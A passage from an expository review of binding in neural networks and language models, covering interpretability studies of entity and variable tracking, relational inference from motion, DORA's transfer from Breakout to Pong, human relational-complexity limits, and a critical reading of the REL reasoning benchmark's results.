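*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found evidence for the second strategy in four Gemma and Llama models. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly after the swap sentence, and most strongly at the final token. Information about the object went directly from its original mention to the final token. If the model had rewritten its record, this information should have passed through the updated box. In effect, a question about box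 B makes the model look up tag 1 instead of tag 2, while the apple keeps its original tag.

In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of the questions, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model and 34 per cent for random sets of heads of the same size. One group of heads determines where the model attends. Oh and Demberg replaced the attention pattern of these heads with the pattern from a prompt whose answer was in a different place, which strongly raised the score of the object in that place in the original prompt. When the pattern came from a control prompt with different objects in the same places, the score of the control's answer hardly rose. These heads therefore pass on the object's position and not the object itself.

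Following variables in a computer program requires the same ability, often over several steps. Given b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs of 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and irrelevant assignments in between. The model first learned only to answer with a number. Then it mostly picked the number in the first or second line, which was right 56 per cent of the time. Finally, its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9 per cent.

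Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and tracked the effect through the network. In the example, the 8 moves over successive layers from the line b = 8 to the line q = b, then to z = q, and finally to the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network reuses some components. For chains of four steps, the interventions could trace only the first two. The network also kept its early shortcut of copying the number in the first line to the end almost immediately. It still did this when that number was the answer, and used the general method where the shortcut would fail.

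Variable names and numbers occupy separate parts of the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues exchanged only the part for numbers, the answer changed as predicted 92 per cent of the time. Exchanging the part for variable names had the predicted effect 87 per cent of the time. The programs used 26 letters and ten digits, so the training set almost certainly contained every pairing of a letter with a digit, and the test covered only new arrangements of assignments.

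### Several facts about one object

One tag per pair is not enough when an object has several attributes. If box A contains an apple and comes from Austria, and box B contains a banana and comes from Belgium, tag 2 marks both the banana and Belgium. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) reports that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Both follow the order in which the text introduces the entities and relations, so the banana has the indices 2 and 1, and Belgium has 2 and 2. Both indices could be read almost perfectly from a few directions in the middle layers, and the attributes formed a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

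Dai and colleagues then tested whether the models use the grid. They asked questions like "Box A to Austria, box B to?", where the model had to take the relation from "Austria" and the entity from "box B". When they shifted the relation index on the word corresponding to "Austria", the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer under the next relation rose. Disturbing the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

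In stories about what people believe, a model must also bind each fact to the character who believes it. In the stories Prakash and colleagues wrote, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see the other. The model might be asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the token for each drink stores the order numbers of the character and the container, and a number for the drink itself. The model uses the character and the container to find the drink's number, then uses that number to find the drink.

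Prakash and colleagues demonstrated the two steps using a second story with different drinks, in which the answer was the first drink mentioned. They copied the vector at the final token from the run on that story into the run on the original. When they copied it at about layer 56 or later, the model output the second story's answer, "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which was the wrong answer to both questions. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the vector at those layers must encode "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink. The model had answered all 80 stories in the analysis correctly, so the analysis doesn't show what goes wrong when it fails.

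If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, Bob should know about the coffee too. The model then uses one more lookback, with a tag on the sentence about who can see whom. This lookback seems to fetch the order number of the observed character, although Prakash and colleagues say that exactly what it fetches cannot be determined from stories with two characters.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." It found a small set of directions that determines whether a model reports the real colour or the painted one. In three small models, directions trained to control one such contrast also controlled others, including belief versus reality and past versus present, so belief was not a special case.

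### Roles in a pattern

A binding ID identifies the fact an item belongs to, but not the item's role. In these prompts the role is obvious, since one item is a box and the other is a fruit. In the ABA sequences that Marcus used with infants, any word can play either role, and only its relation to the other words determines which. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two complete sequences and the start of a third, all made of random tokens in either an ABA or an ABB pattern. The model completed the third sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time.

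Suppose a model should complete the prompt "apple box apple, banana lid banana, cherry jar" with "cherry". Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work one after another.

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables. At the second "apple", such a head attends to the first "apple" because the words match. What it brings back is mainly the position of the match, first in its sequence, and not the word. This marks the second "apple" as an A, and the second "banana" becomes an A in the same way. In an ABB sequence such as "box apple apple", the match is with the second word, so the last word becomes a B.
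2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern. From the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each complete sequence, find an A both times and predict another A.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the variable back into a word. They look for the A in the unfinished sequence, which is "cherry", and copy it.

To test the early and middle stages, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. In the example, the other prompt would be "box apple apple, lid banana banana, jar cherry", which follows ABB and also has the answer "cherry". If the copied vector stands for a variable, copying it from this prompt into the first one should replace A with B, and the model should answer "jar", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying the outputs of the heads shifted the model towards that answer. They also switched heads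 off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for each of the three groups, whereas in a control experiment they had to switch off almost all the heads to get the same result.

The symbolic induction heads are almost unrelated to ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it (the two scores had a correlation of 0.13). They overlap much more with heads known to carry a summary of the task the examples illustrate (0.82).

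This circuit comes close to role-filler independence, because "apple" and "banana" receive nearly the same code when they play the same role. However, the outputs of the early and middle heads still contain some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained smaller transformers on a similar task and found symbol abstraction heads, but these networks applied the rule by rotating the vectors of the last two words instead of using induction and retrieval heads.

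### Binding in images

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into tokens, one for each small patch, and a language model reads these tokens together with the text. If an image shows an apple, a bell and a key in a row, the model must bind each object to its place to answer what is to the right of the bell.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. At the final token they found the same sequence of steps as in text. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the final token's vector from a run on a second image into a run on the original image had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model name whatever stood in the corresponding place in the original image, and from layer 23 it made the model give the second image's answer.

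Most of the information about order comes from the vision encoder, and some of it is in the background around the objects. Cui and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a vector, to tell an object's place in the row from its tokens. The probe gave the same answers for the empty background in strips above and below each object. Swapping the tokens of the left and right objects did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the objects together with their strips did.

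The language model can partly compensate when the image tokens carry no order information. Cui and colleagues removed this information by replacing each object's tokens with those of the same object in the middle of an otherwise empty image, and the background tokens with those of a blank image. Accuracy dropped a lot but stayed above chance. Exchanging only the object tokens in the middle layers now changed the answer, so the language model had worked out an order itself.

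Cui and colleagues also used the probe to correct mistakes on photographs. The models had to say whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, and the researchers added the probe's directions to every image token to strengthen the signal. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and from 60 to 82 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B. This corrected 40 and 55 per cent of the errors, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for random directions. These figures overstate the benefit because the strength was chosen separately for each image, but the gains persisted when it was chosen on other images. So in many of the failures, the models had information about where the objects were, but the signal was too weak.

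A model may also bind features to the wrong objects, for example by swapping the colours of two shapes. Psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction when people make it. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models tell objects apart using an index of their positions that does not depend on the objects' content, and traced binding errors to failures of this index.

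Objects that share features make such failures more likely. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examines a search task in which a model must say whether an image contains, for example, a green T. Some of the other shapes shared one feature with the target, as a red T would, and others shared none. The errors came from interference between the partly overlapping codes for objects that shared a feature. A conjunctive code would avoid this interference but would lose what the green T and the red T have in common.

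Counting requires even more bindings. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that a model has to identify each sphere in an image separately to count them, so the number of bindings grows with the number of objects in the scene.

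## Inferring which relation holds and which object fills each role

The box prompts state every fact in text, so the model only has to store the facts and look them up. A video of moving balls has no such text, so something has to choose the relation and the objects that take part in it before tensor products, attention or any other mechanism can bind an object to a role.

The number of options grows quickly with the number of objects. "A divides B from C" has three roles, so ten objects can fill them in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways. Choosing a whole structure is much harder. Five objects make 20 ordered pairs, and if each pair either has a link or doesn't, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible graphs. For ten objects, there are about 10^27.

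Knowing the kind of relation rules out most of these graphs. If a link means "heavier than" and all five objects differ in weight, only 120 of the million graphs are possible, one for each ordering of the objects. Greff and colleagues regard this sort of consistency as an important guide to the right structure, along with any mismatch between what a structure predicts and what the network observes. To use consistency, a network has to choose the links jointly. Judging each pair separately takes only 20 yes-or-no decisions, but the network might conclude that A outweighs B, B outweighs C and C outweighs A.

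### Supplied graphs, complete graphs and attention

The simplest solution is for a designer to supply the graph or a rule for drawing it. Common rules link objects that are close together, or words that a parser connects. The obvious graph can work poorly, however. In *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) predicted how the joints of a walking person move, and the links of the skeleton were a poor choice. Their method found links between the hands and the other extremities more useful.

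A designer can also connect every pair of objects, as the relation network does. This omits no relation, but the graph then contains no information about which objects depend on which. Suppose B is heavier than A, and A turns out to be too heavy for a shelf. If A links only to B, the graph specifies that the discovery affects B. In a complete graph, A links to every object, and the network has to learn which of them the discovery affects. Greff and colleagues conclude that a complete graph loses the generalisation that the correct graph would provide.

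Attention puts weights on the links of a complete graph. Because the weights depend on the input, they act as a soft graph that changes with it. The network still computes a message for every pair, including those with almost no weight. In ordinary attention, the message from B depends only on B. If B is both heavier than A and next to A, a single set of weights can scale that message but cannot turn it into two different messages, one for each relation. Using several attention heads helps, since each has its own weights and messages.

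### Inferring links from motion

Kipf and colleagues designed neural relational inference to produce an explicit graph. In one of their simulations, invisible springs join some pairs of moving particles. The network receives the particles' positions and velocities over time but no information about the springs. Its encoder infers the links, and its decoder uses them to predict the motion.

The encoder starts with a complete graph and computes

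h_j = f_1(x_j)

h_ij = f_2(h_i, h_j)

h_j' = f_3(Σ_i h_ij)

e_ij = f_4(h_i', h_j'),

where x_j is the whole recorded path of object j and each f is a small learned network. A softmax turns e_ij into a probability for each type of link, such as "spring" and "no spring". The encoder looks at each pair twice because two particles may move alike without a spring between them, if both have springs to a third. The vector h_ij depends only on the two particles themselves, whereas e_ij also reflects the others.

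The decoder is a graph network with a separate message function f^k for each type of link:

x_j(t+1) = x_j(t) + g( Σ_i Σ_k z_ij,k f^k(x_i(t), x_j(t)) ).

Here z_ij,k is 1 if the link from i to j is of type k and 0 otherwise. During training, z is a softened random sample from the encoder's probabilities, so gradients can pass back to the encoder.

The encoder is trained without labels for the correct links and improves only because better links lead to better predictions. A second term in the training objective keeps its link probabilities close to a prior, which can favour having few links. This training can easily fail because particles move at nearly constant speed over a single time step, so a decoder could ignore the links and still predict well. Kipf and colleagues therefore trained the decoder to predict ten steps ahead, where the errors from ignoring the links accumulate.

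They also simulated charged particles, which attract or repel each other, and oscillators, some of which influence one another's rhythm. The two kinds of link were equally likely, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of links the encoder classified correctly, with and without training on the right answers.

| System | Objects | Learned from motion alone | Trained on the right answers |
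|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Springs | 10 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charged particles | 5 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Charged particles | 10 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators | 5 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Oscillators | 10 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

The experiment with ten particles and springs is also a test of combinatorial generalisation, although Kipf and colleagues don't present it as one. Five particles make ten pairs and allow 1,024 arrangements of springs, so 50,000 training examples would cover practically all of them. Ten particles make 45 pairs and allow about 35 trillion arrangements, so almost every arrangement in the test was new. The encoder still classified 98.4 per cent of the links correctly, but if the errors were independent, it would get all 45 links in an arrangement right only about half the time.

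How much the inferred links improved predictions depended on the system. Given 49 time steps, the decoder predicted the next 20. With springs, the error at the last step was about 300 times as large when a complete graph without link types replaced the inferred links. With charged particles, it was only about 30 per cent larger. Predictions from the inferred graph for the charged particles were also close to those from the true graph, even though about one link in six was wrong. Distant particles hardly affect each other, so mistakes about their links have little effect on the predictions. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the right structure. On real recordings of a common basketball manoeuvre, the method did no better than a complete graph.

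Two assumptions limit the method. The first is that the links are independent of one another. *Neural Relational Inference with Efficient Message Passing Mechanisms* (2021) criticises this for ignoring how relations coexist, and adds prior knowledge about relations, such as symmetry. The second, made during training, is that the links never change. In the walking data, the useful links depended on the phase of the stride, and rerunning the encoder at every time step improved predictions considerably. *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes an extension in which the decoder receives a new set of links for each time step.

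### Discovering relations by comparing examples

The encoder sorts links into types, but the designers fix the number of types in advance, and each type's meaning is stored in the weights of its message function. DORA, which binds roles to fillers by timing, learns a separate representation of each role. This is difficult because people never see "above" by itself, only particular things above other things. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* how DORA separates the relation from the things by comparing examples.

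Suppose DORA compares a red ball and a green paddle, each of which is higher than something else. It activates both feature lists together, and the features they share receive about twice as much input as the rest. A new unit forms connections to the active features in proportion to their activity, so it responds mainly to what the ball and the paddle have in common. After more comparisons, very little remains except "higher than something", which DORA can then bind to any object. The roles "higher" and "lower" occur together because an object can only be higher than another that is lower. When DORA compares two scenes that contain both roles, another new unit links them into a two-place relation, above(ball, paddle).

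Inferring that one object is higher than another requires a feature that means "higher" whatever the actual heights. DORA derives this feature from a code in which larger magnitudes activate more units. If one object's height activates seven units and another's activates four, the difference is three, and it is positive for any pair in which the first object is higher. The representation of the object with the larger magnitude fires first, and the network learns separate sets of features for firing first, firing second and firing together, which come to mean "more", "less" and "same". These features work for width as well as height, because only the size of the input matters. But the circuit would also label one colour as "more" than another if it received colours, and Doumas and colleagues leave largely open when DORA should use it.

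In the first simulation, DORA received 150 images with two to five shapes each, and no feedback. Within 1,000 learning trials it had learned all 15 of the relations it could have, such as "above", "wider" and "same size". This took about 10,000 trials when the objects had 50 measurable dimensions instead of five, along with 1,000 irrelevant features each. Two experiments with people in Doumas and Hummel (2013), *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication*, also provide some support, confirming DORA's prediction that comparison is central to discovering new relations.

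### From Breakout to Pong

Doumas and colleagues then tested whether DORA could use relations from one video game in another. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball at bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down at the side, and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent.

DORA first played 250 games of Breakout making random moves and learned relations from the screens. It then played 1,000 games using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a table of the reward expected from each move in each situation. This produced rules such as moving right when the ball is to the right of the paddle.

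DORA had no further training for Pong. It represented a move as a relation between the paddle's positions before and after, so moving right in Breakout was right-of(new paddle, old paddle) and moving up in Pong was above(new paddle, old paddle). These relations share the feature "more", so DORA matched moving up with moving right. It then copied the Breakout rule and replaced each part with its match, which gave a new rule to move up if the ball is above the paddle.

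After learning Breakout, DORA played Pong well, both in its first game and over 100 games. Four comparison networks also learned Breakout well, after between 4,002 and 31,003 games, but all scored zero on Pong. One was a standard deep reinforcement learning network. The other three (a second deep reinforcement learning network, a network trained on correct moves, and a graph network) received the same preprocessed objects as DORA, so having separate objects was not enough for transfer. People who practised either game also did better at the other.

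Further simulations suggest that the bindings were essential. Doumas and colleagues weakened the inhibition that keeps roles and fillers firing at different times. When they did this from the start, DORA learned no useful roles and still played Breakout poorly after 20,000 games. When they did it only after training, DORA played Breakout well but failed at Pong. In another simulation, DORA learned its relations from 300 CLEVR images instead of game screens. It then needed only 800 games to learn Breakout, and transferred to Pong as before.

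A second comparison is less informative. The other networks forgot how to play Breakout after training on Pong, whereas DORA returned to it with little difficulty. But DORA did no learning during Pong, so nothing could overwrite what it had learned from Breakout.

The modellers also used a preprocessor that found the objects and gave their positions, sizes and colours, with magnitudes in the code that DORA needs. More importantly for the problem of choosing a relation, Doumas and colleagues assumed that DORA already knew which of its relations mattered for playing Breakout. These were the horizontal position of the ball relative to the paddle and the ball's horizontal movement since the previous moment. Each has three possible values, so there are nine situations, and with three moves the table has 27 entries. Every additional three-way comparison triples the table, and ten comparisons would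 give 59,049 situations. Doumas and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would have to select the relevant relations from a very large set. A follow-up, *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), tests a model on Breakout, Pong and Demon Attack, which involve increasing numbers of candidate relations.

DORA learned what "above" and "right of" mean, and inferred which relation in Pong corresponds to which in Breakout. It did not work out for itself that it should attend to horizontal position in Breakout.

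### Revising the objects and the structure together

Neural relational inference and DORA both start with a fixed set of objects. The sentence "The old man the boat" shows why this can be a mistake. Readers usually take "the old man" as one unit and expect a verb, but the next words are "the boat". Even a search through every possible graph over these two units would fail, because no word is left to relate them. The reader has to break up the first unit, so that "the old" refers to old people and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew", which gives the structure man(the old, the boat). Greff and colleagues conclude that the process that infers structure must be able to send feedback to the process that forms the objects.

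A garden-path sentence leads the reader to a wrong analysis first. Many such sentences require the reader to revise only which role an object fills. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer as the thing hunted and then discover that it is the subject of "ran". *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) distinguishes this type, in which a subject first seems to be a grammatical object, from sentences in which a verb first seems to be part of a noun phrase.

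*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) tries to measure the revision itself in text, using a parser that assigns probabilities to all the possible grammatical structures after each word. After "The old man", most of the probability should be on structures in which "man" is a noun, and after the next word, "the", it should move towards those in which "man" is the main verb. The paper uses the size of this shift to predict how hard the sentence is to read at that point. Unlike a method that commits to one graph, the parser never has to start again, because the less likely structure always had some probability.

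People often don't complete the revision, and the first interpretation lingers. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tests this in people and language models with questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't specify what he hunted, so "yes" counts as an error. The misreading can also affect how people complete the next sentence. In a 2006 experiment, people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 29.1 per cent when a comma in the first sentence had prevented the misreading.

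*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) finds that language models keep similar traces of an abandoned analysis, even as they adapt towards the structure that turned out to be right. When a later sentence corrects a statement, the old value also continues to influence the model's predictions, although through a different mechanism. A model can therefore adopt a new binding without fully undoing the old one.

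## How many roles can be bound at once

A system that has worked out which objects fill which roles still has to hold those bindings while it reasons, and people can hold only a few at once. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" contains three facts (the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept), but most readers cannot work out who did what. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, use this sentence to argue that human reasoning is limited by the number of roles a person must bind at once, not by the amount of information. They call that number relational complexity.

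### What counts towards complexity

The relational complexity of a reasoning step is the number of variables that interact in it, so that none can be settled without considering the others. A task is as complex as its most complex step, assuming people use the least demanding method available to them. Counting a box of peas therefore has low complexity, even though it takes many steps.

A relation's arity sets only an upper limit on its complexity, because some relations with three roles split into relations with two. Suppose John plays tennis at the school, John plays soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. Two lists can hold these facts, one of who plays what and one of where people play each game. Joining the lists gives back exactly these three facts, so the complexity is two. If Mark also plays soccer at the school, the second list has soccer in both places, and joining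 the lists produces "John plays soccer at the school", which is not one of the facts. Splitting the facts by player or by place also produces errors, so the complexity is three.

By the same test, the scales puzzle has a complexity of three, although "heavier than" has only two roles. If we know only that C outweighs B, B could be second or third heaviest, and if we know only that B outweighs A, B could be heaviest or second heaviest. We need both facts together to place B in the middle.

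### Evidence for a limit of about four

In an experiment that Halford and colleagues describe, adults read statements such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "John is smarter than Stan" one at a time, and said "beep" whenever they heard a tone. They responded to the tone more slowly while reading the second statement, which they had to combine with the first. This slowing did not occur in a control task with two unrelated statements. Combining relations therefore takes effort, but the experiment doesn't show how many roles people can bind at once.

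The figure of four comes partly from research on memory, which suggests that people can deal with three to five chunks at once. A chunk, such as a digit or a whole word, counts as one item however much information it contains. Halford and colleagues argue by analogy, treating each chunk as the filler of one role.

Sentences provide more direct evidence. Andrews and Halford asked people to rate sentences with one to five roles, and the only ones participants called incomprehensible had four or five. Of those judgements, 88 per cent concerned five-role sentences, nearly all of which had one clause nested inside another. Sentences with as many roles but no nesting rarely caused trouble, because readers could assign the roles a few at a time.

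*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested academics and graduate students on graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on all the others. The participants were used to such data, but they were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The study puts the limit at four variables, but the 1998 article also counted the outcome as a variable, which would make a four-way interaction a relation between five variables.

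The limit also rises with age. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (2015), most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

*Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse relational complexity with general demands on working memory, the short-term store for information in use. But bindings also seem to be a large part of what limits working memory. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) found that people made more errors when they had to remember longer lists of words, mostly by choosing another word from the same list. They hardly ever chose a word that wasn't on the list, so they still knew which words they had seen.

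### Chunks and steps

People deal with more complex problems by reducing the number of things they have to relate at once. One way is to treat several variables as a single chunk. For example, speed depends on distance and time, but a driver can read it from a dial as one number and then relate it to something else, as in acceleration. While speed is treated as one number, however, its relation to distance and time can't be used. To work out what happens to the speed when the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to consider all three variables. Chunks also take time to learn, so they help little with an unfamiliar problem.

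The other way is to work in steps. Checking whether 4/8 = 12/24 involves four numbers, but a person can turn each fraction into 0.5 and compare the results, which never takes more than three numbers at a time. Someone has to plan the steps, though, and that can be the hardest part. Consider the puzzle "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The answer is Wednesday, and the arithmetic is easy. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics, Halford and colleagues explain that people find the puzzle hard because they must understand its whole structure before they can break it into steps.

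According to the same reply, the hardest step in putting items in order involves three items, however long the list, so ordering eight items does not have a complexity of eight. For example, if A comes before both B and C, the order could be ABC or ACB, and learning that B comes before C settles it.

### What each extra role costs

Halford and colleagues explain the human limit by the cost of representing relations in a neural network. The tensor products described earlier multiply each filler by its role. Their version multiplies a vector for the relation by the vectors for all its fillers, as in loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary. If each vector has d numbers and the relation has k roles, the network needs

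d^(k+1) units.

With d = 10, the network needs 1,000 units for two roles, 10,000 for three and 100,000 for four. A grid of role-filler pairs needs only 10 × 4 = 40 units for a fact with four roles, but storing several facts about one relation in the same grid causes confusion between them. The larger network avoids this confusion. Its steep growth comes from storing many facts together without labels, and other ways of binding avoid this growth.

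The formula also doesn't explain why the limit should be exactly four, since each extra role multiplies the number of units needed by ten. The network doesn't need all of its units either. In one simulation with 16 numbers per vector and four roles, it could still distinguish the facts it had stored from other combinations after the experimenters deleted nearly 94 per cent of its million or so units. That left as many units as a complete network has for three roles. Halford and colleagues therefore describe the limit as soft.

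Networks that bind by synchrony are limited instead by how many groups of units can fire at separate times within one cycle. *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition* (Senoussi, Verbeke and Verguts, 2022) describes a simulated network that held three bindings when it ran at about six cycles per second but only two at about ten. At the faster rate, a third binding disappeared, pushed out another or merged with one. The paper also cites a study in which people had a higher working memory capacity when their brains were electrically stimulated at four cycles per second than at seven.

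Estimates suggest that the brain can fit about five groups into each cycle. Halford and colleagues assign one group to the relation and four to its fillers, and four fillers matches the human limit. In LISA, however, each group consists of a role and its filler, so five groups would allow five roles.

Neither limit applies directly to a transformer, which keeps a separate vector for every token, so its storage grows only linearly with the number of tokens. But attention compares one query with one key at a time, so the network has to use several heads or layers to represent a relation between many objects.

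*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) found traces of relations with three to six roles in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. An ordered set of vectors has an orientation, much as the turn from one arrow to another is clockwise or anticlockwise. Sets of tokens from the same relation had more consistent orientations than sets that mixed relations, and the difference was greatest when the number of vectors in a set equalled the number of roles. But this pattern is not evidence that the models can reason with all six bindings.

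### Testing language models with REL

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025, on REL, a set of generated puzzles in algebra, biology and chemistry. It concludes that accuracy falls as relational complexity rises, even when the number of objects stays the same.

In the algebra puzzles, the model has to find a missing number in a grid or a three-dimensional block. There are eight possible answers, so guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time.

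| Rule | Complexity, as REL counts it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers in a row are the same | 1 | Almost perfect |
| Each number is the previous one plus or minus a fixed amount | 2 | Almost perfect |
| Every row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | At n = 30, Claude and Gemini were guessing |
| The last number is the sum of the others, with a plus or minus sign for each column | n | At n = 9, GPT-5.2 scored 21 per cent and the others were guessing |
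| Each number depends on four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64 per cent on small blocks, 77–87 on large ones |
| Each number depends on five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50 per cent on small blocks, 53–64 on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12 per cent at every size |

Accuracy was clearly lower for rules with five earlier numbers than for rules with four, and this is the fairest comparison because the rules are otherwise alike. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. A model can find which number is missing from a reordered row by looking for each number from a complete row in the incomplete one, which involves two numbers at a time. The complexity by the 1998 definition is therefore far below 30.

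The rule with plus and minus signs also requires a search. There are 4 possible patterns of signs when n = 3, 256 when n = 9, and more than 500 million when n = 30. On the reordering puzzles, Claude often kept going back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually chose the right one and then almost always found the missing number.

The hardest rule may not have a complexity of six. REL's instructions for generating the blocks define only four neighbours for each number, all in the same layer, with the edges wrapping round. If the puzzles follow those instructions, the models did better on a rule with five inputs than on the hardest rule, which has four. Something other than arity, such as the modular arithmetic or the wrapping, would then have made the hardest rule so difficult.

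### Finding every species

The biology puzzles give the model DNA sequences from many species and a tree showing how the species are related. Distantly related species sometimes share a stretch of DNA that they did not inherit from a recent common ancestor. The model must decide whether this has happened and list exactly the species involved. REL treats the number of these species as the relational complexity. Average accuracy fell from 35 per cent with four such species to 1 per cent with 25.

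A model with no limit on arity could produce the same decline. If it finds each species with probability p, however many there are, it gets a set of m species exactly right with probability p^m. An accuracy of 35 per cent on four species gives p = 0.77, which predicts an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent on 25 species (0.77^25), lower than the models achieved.

A smaller REL experiment allows a closer check of this simple calculation. It compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to look for shared stretches, check that they recurred, and then consult the tree. The table shows the observed accuracy beside the calculation's predictions, with p chosen to match the result for four species.

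| Species | Ordinary prompt | Predicted | Step-by-step prompt | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | (matched) | 65% | (matched) |
| 10 | 15% | 14% | 25% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 7% |

The designers take the shrinking benefit of the step-by-step prompt as evidence that models cannot maintain many bindings in parallel, but the calculation predicts much the same pattern without assuming such a limit. Exact-match scoring may therefore explain most of the fall, although the calculation does not account for species that a model lists by mistake, and the scores are probably based on few questions.

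Errors also seem to accumulate in a test with older models. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.0 per cent on questions about personal relations at complexity 3 and 82.4 per cent at complexity 6. If every element were equally likely to cause an error, doubling the number of elements would square the accuracy, to 86.5 per cent.

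The models' mistakes on the species puzzles only partly fit the calculation, which assumes that a model finds some of the species and misses others. Gemini tended to do this, but Claude often identified relevant species early on and later decided that there were none, and GPT-5.2 favoured species with higher numbers in the list. GPT-5.2 got 20 per cent of the ten-species questions right, whether it was scored on one attempt or the best of five. If the attempts had been independent, the best of five would have given 67 per cent. This suggests that some questions were hard every time, but the evidence is thin, with 15 questions per level.

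REL also used regressions to compare the effect of the number of species with that of other factors, such as prompt length and the distance between species on the tree. The number of species accounted for 24 per cent of the explainable variation for Claude, 32 for Gemini and 44 for GPT-5.2, more than any other factor. This is good evidence that longer prompts did not cause the fall. But the regressions can't separate the effect of a limit on binding from that of the scoring rule, because each extra species adds both a binding and another chance to get the whole answer wrong.

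### More tokens, tools and partial credit

Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 improved accuracy by only about two to three percentage points on two of the algebra rules. A slight shortage of tokens is therefore an unlikely explanation for the errors, but a solver that has to try hundreds of sign patterns might need far more than 16,384.

In REL's hardest chemistry task, the model sees some of the molecules that share a chemical formula and has to list the rest. GPT-5.4, a newer model, found only 9.4 per cent of the missing molecules with access to RDKit, a toolkit for reading and handling molecular structures. REL does not report a score for GPT-5.4 without the toolkit, so the toolkit's effect is unknown. GPT-5.2 found between 10 and 14 per cent unaided, but a smaller share of its suggestions were correct. The difficult part of the task is generating every molecule with a given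 formula, and REL used a different program, Surge, to do this.

This task gave credit for partial answers, and performance declined much more gradually. The three original models found an average of 30.0 per cent of the missing molecules when they saw five molecules and 21.2 per cent when they saw 50. In an easier task, which asked whether all the molecules had the same formula, accuracy rose from 56 to 71 per cent over the same range. Comparing each molecule with a single formula has a complexity of two however many molecules there are, so this result supports distinguishing the number of objects from the number of bindings.

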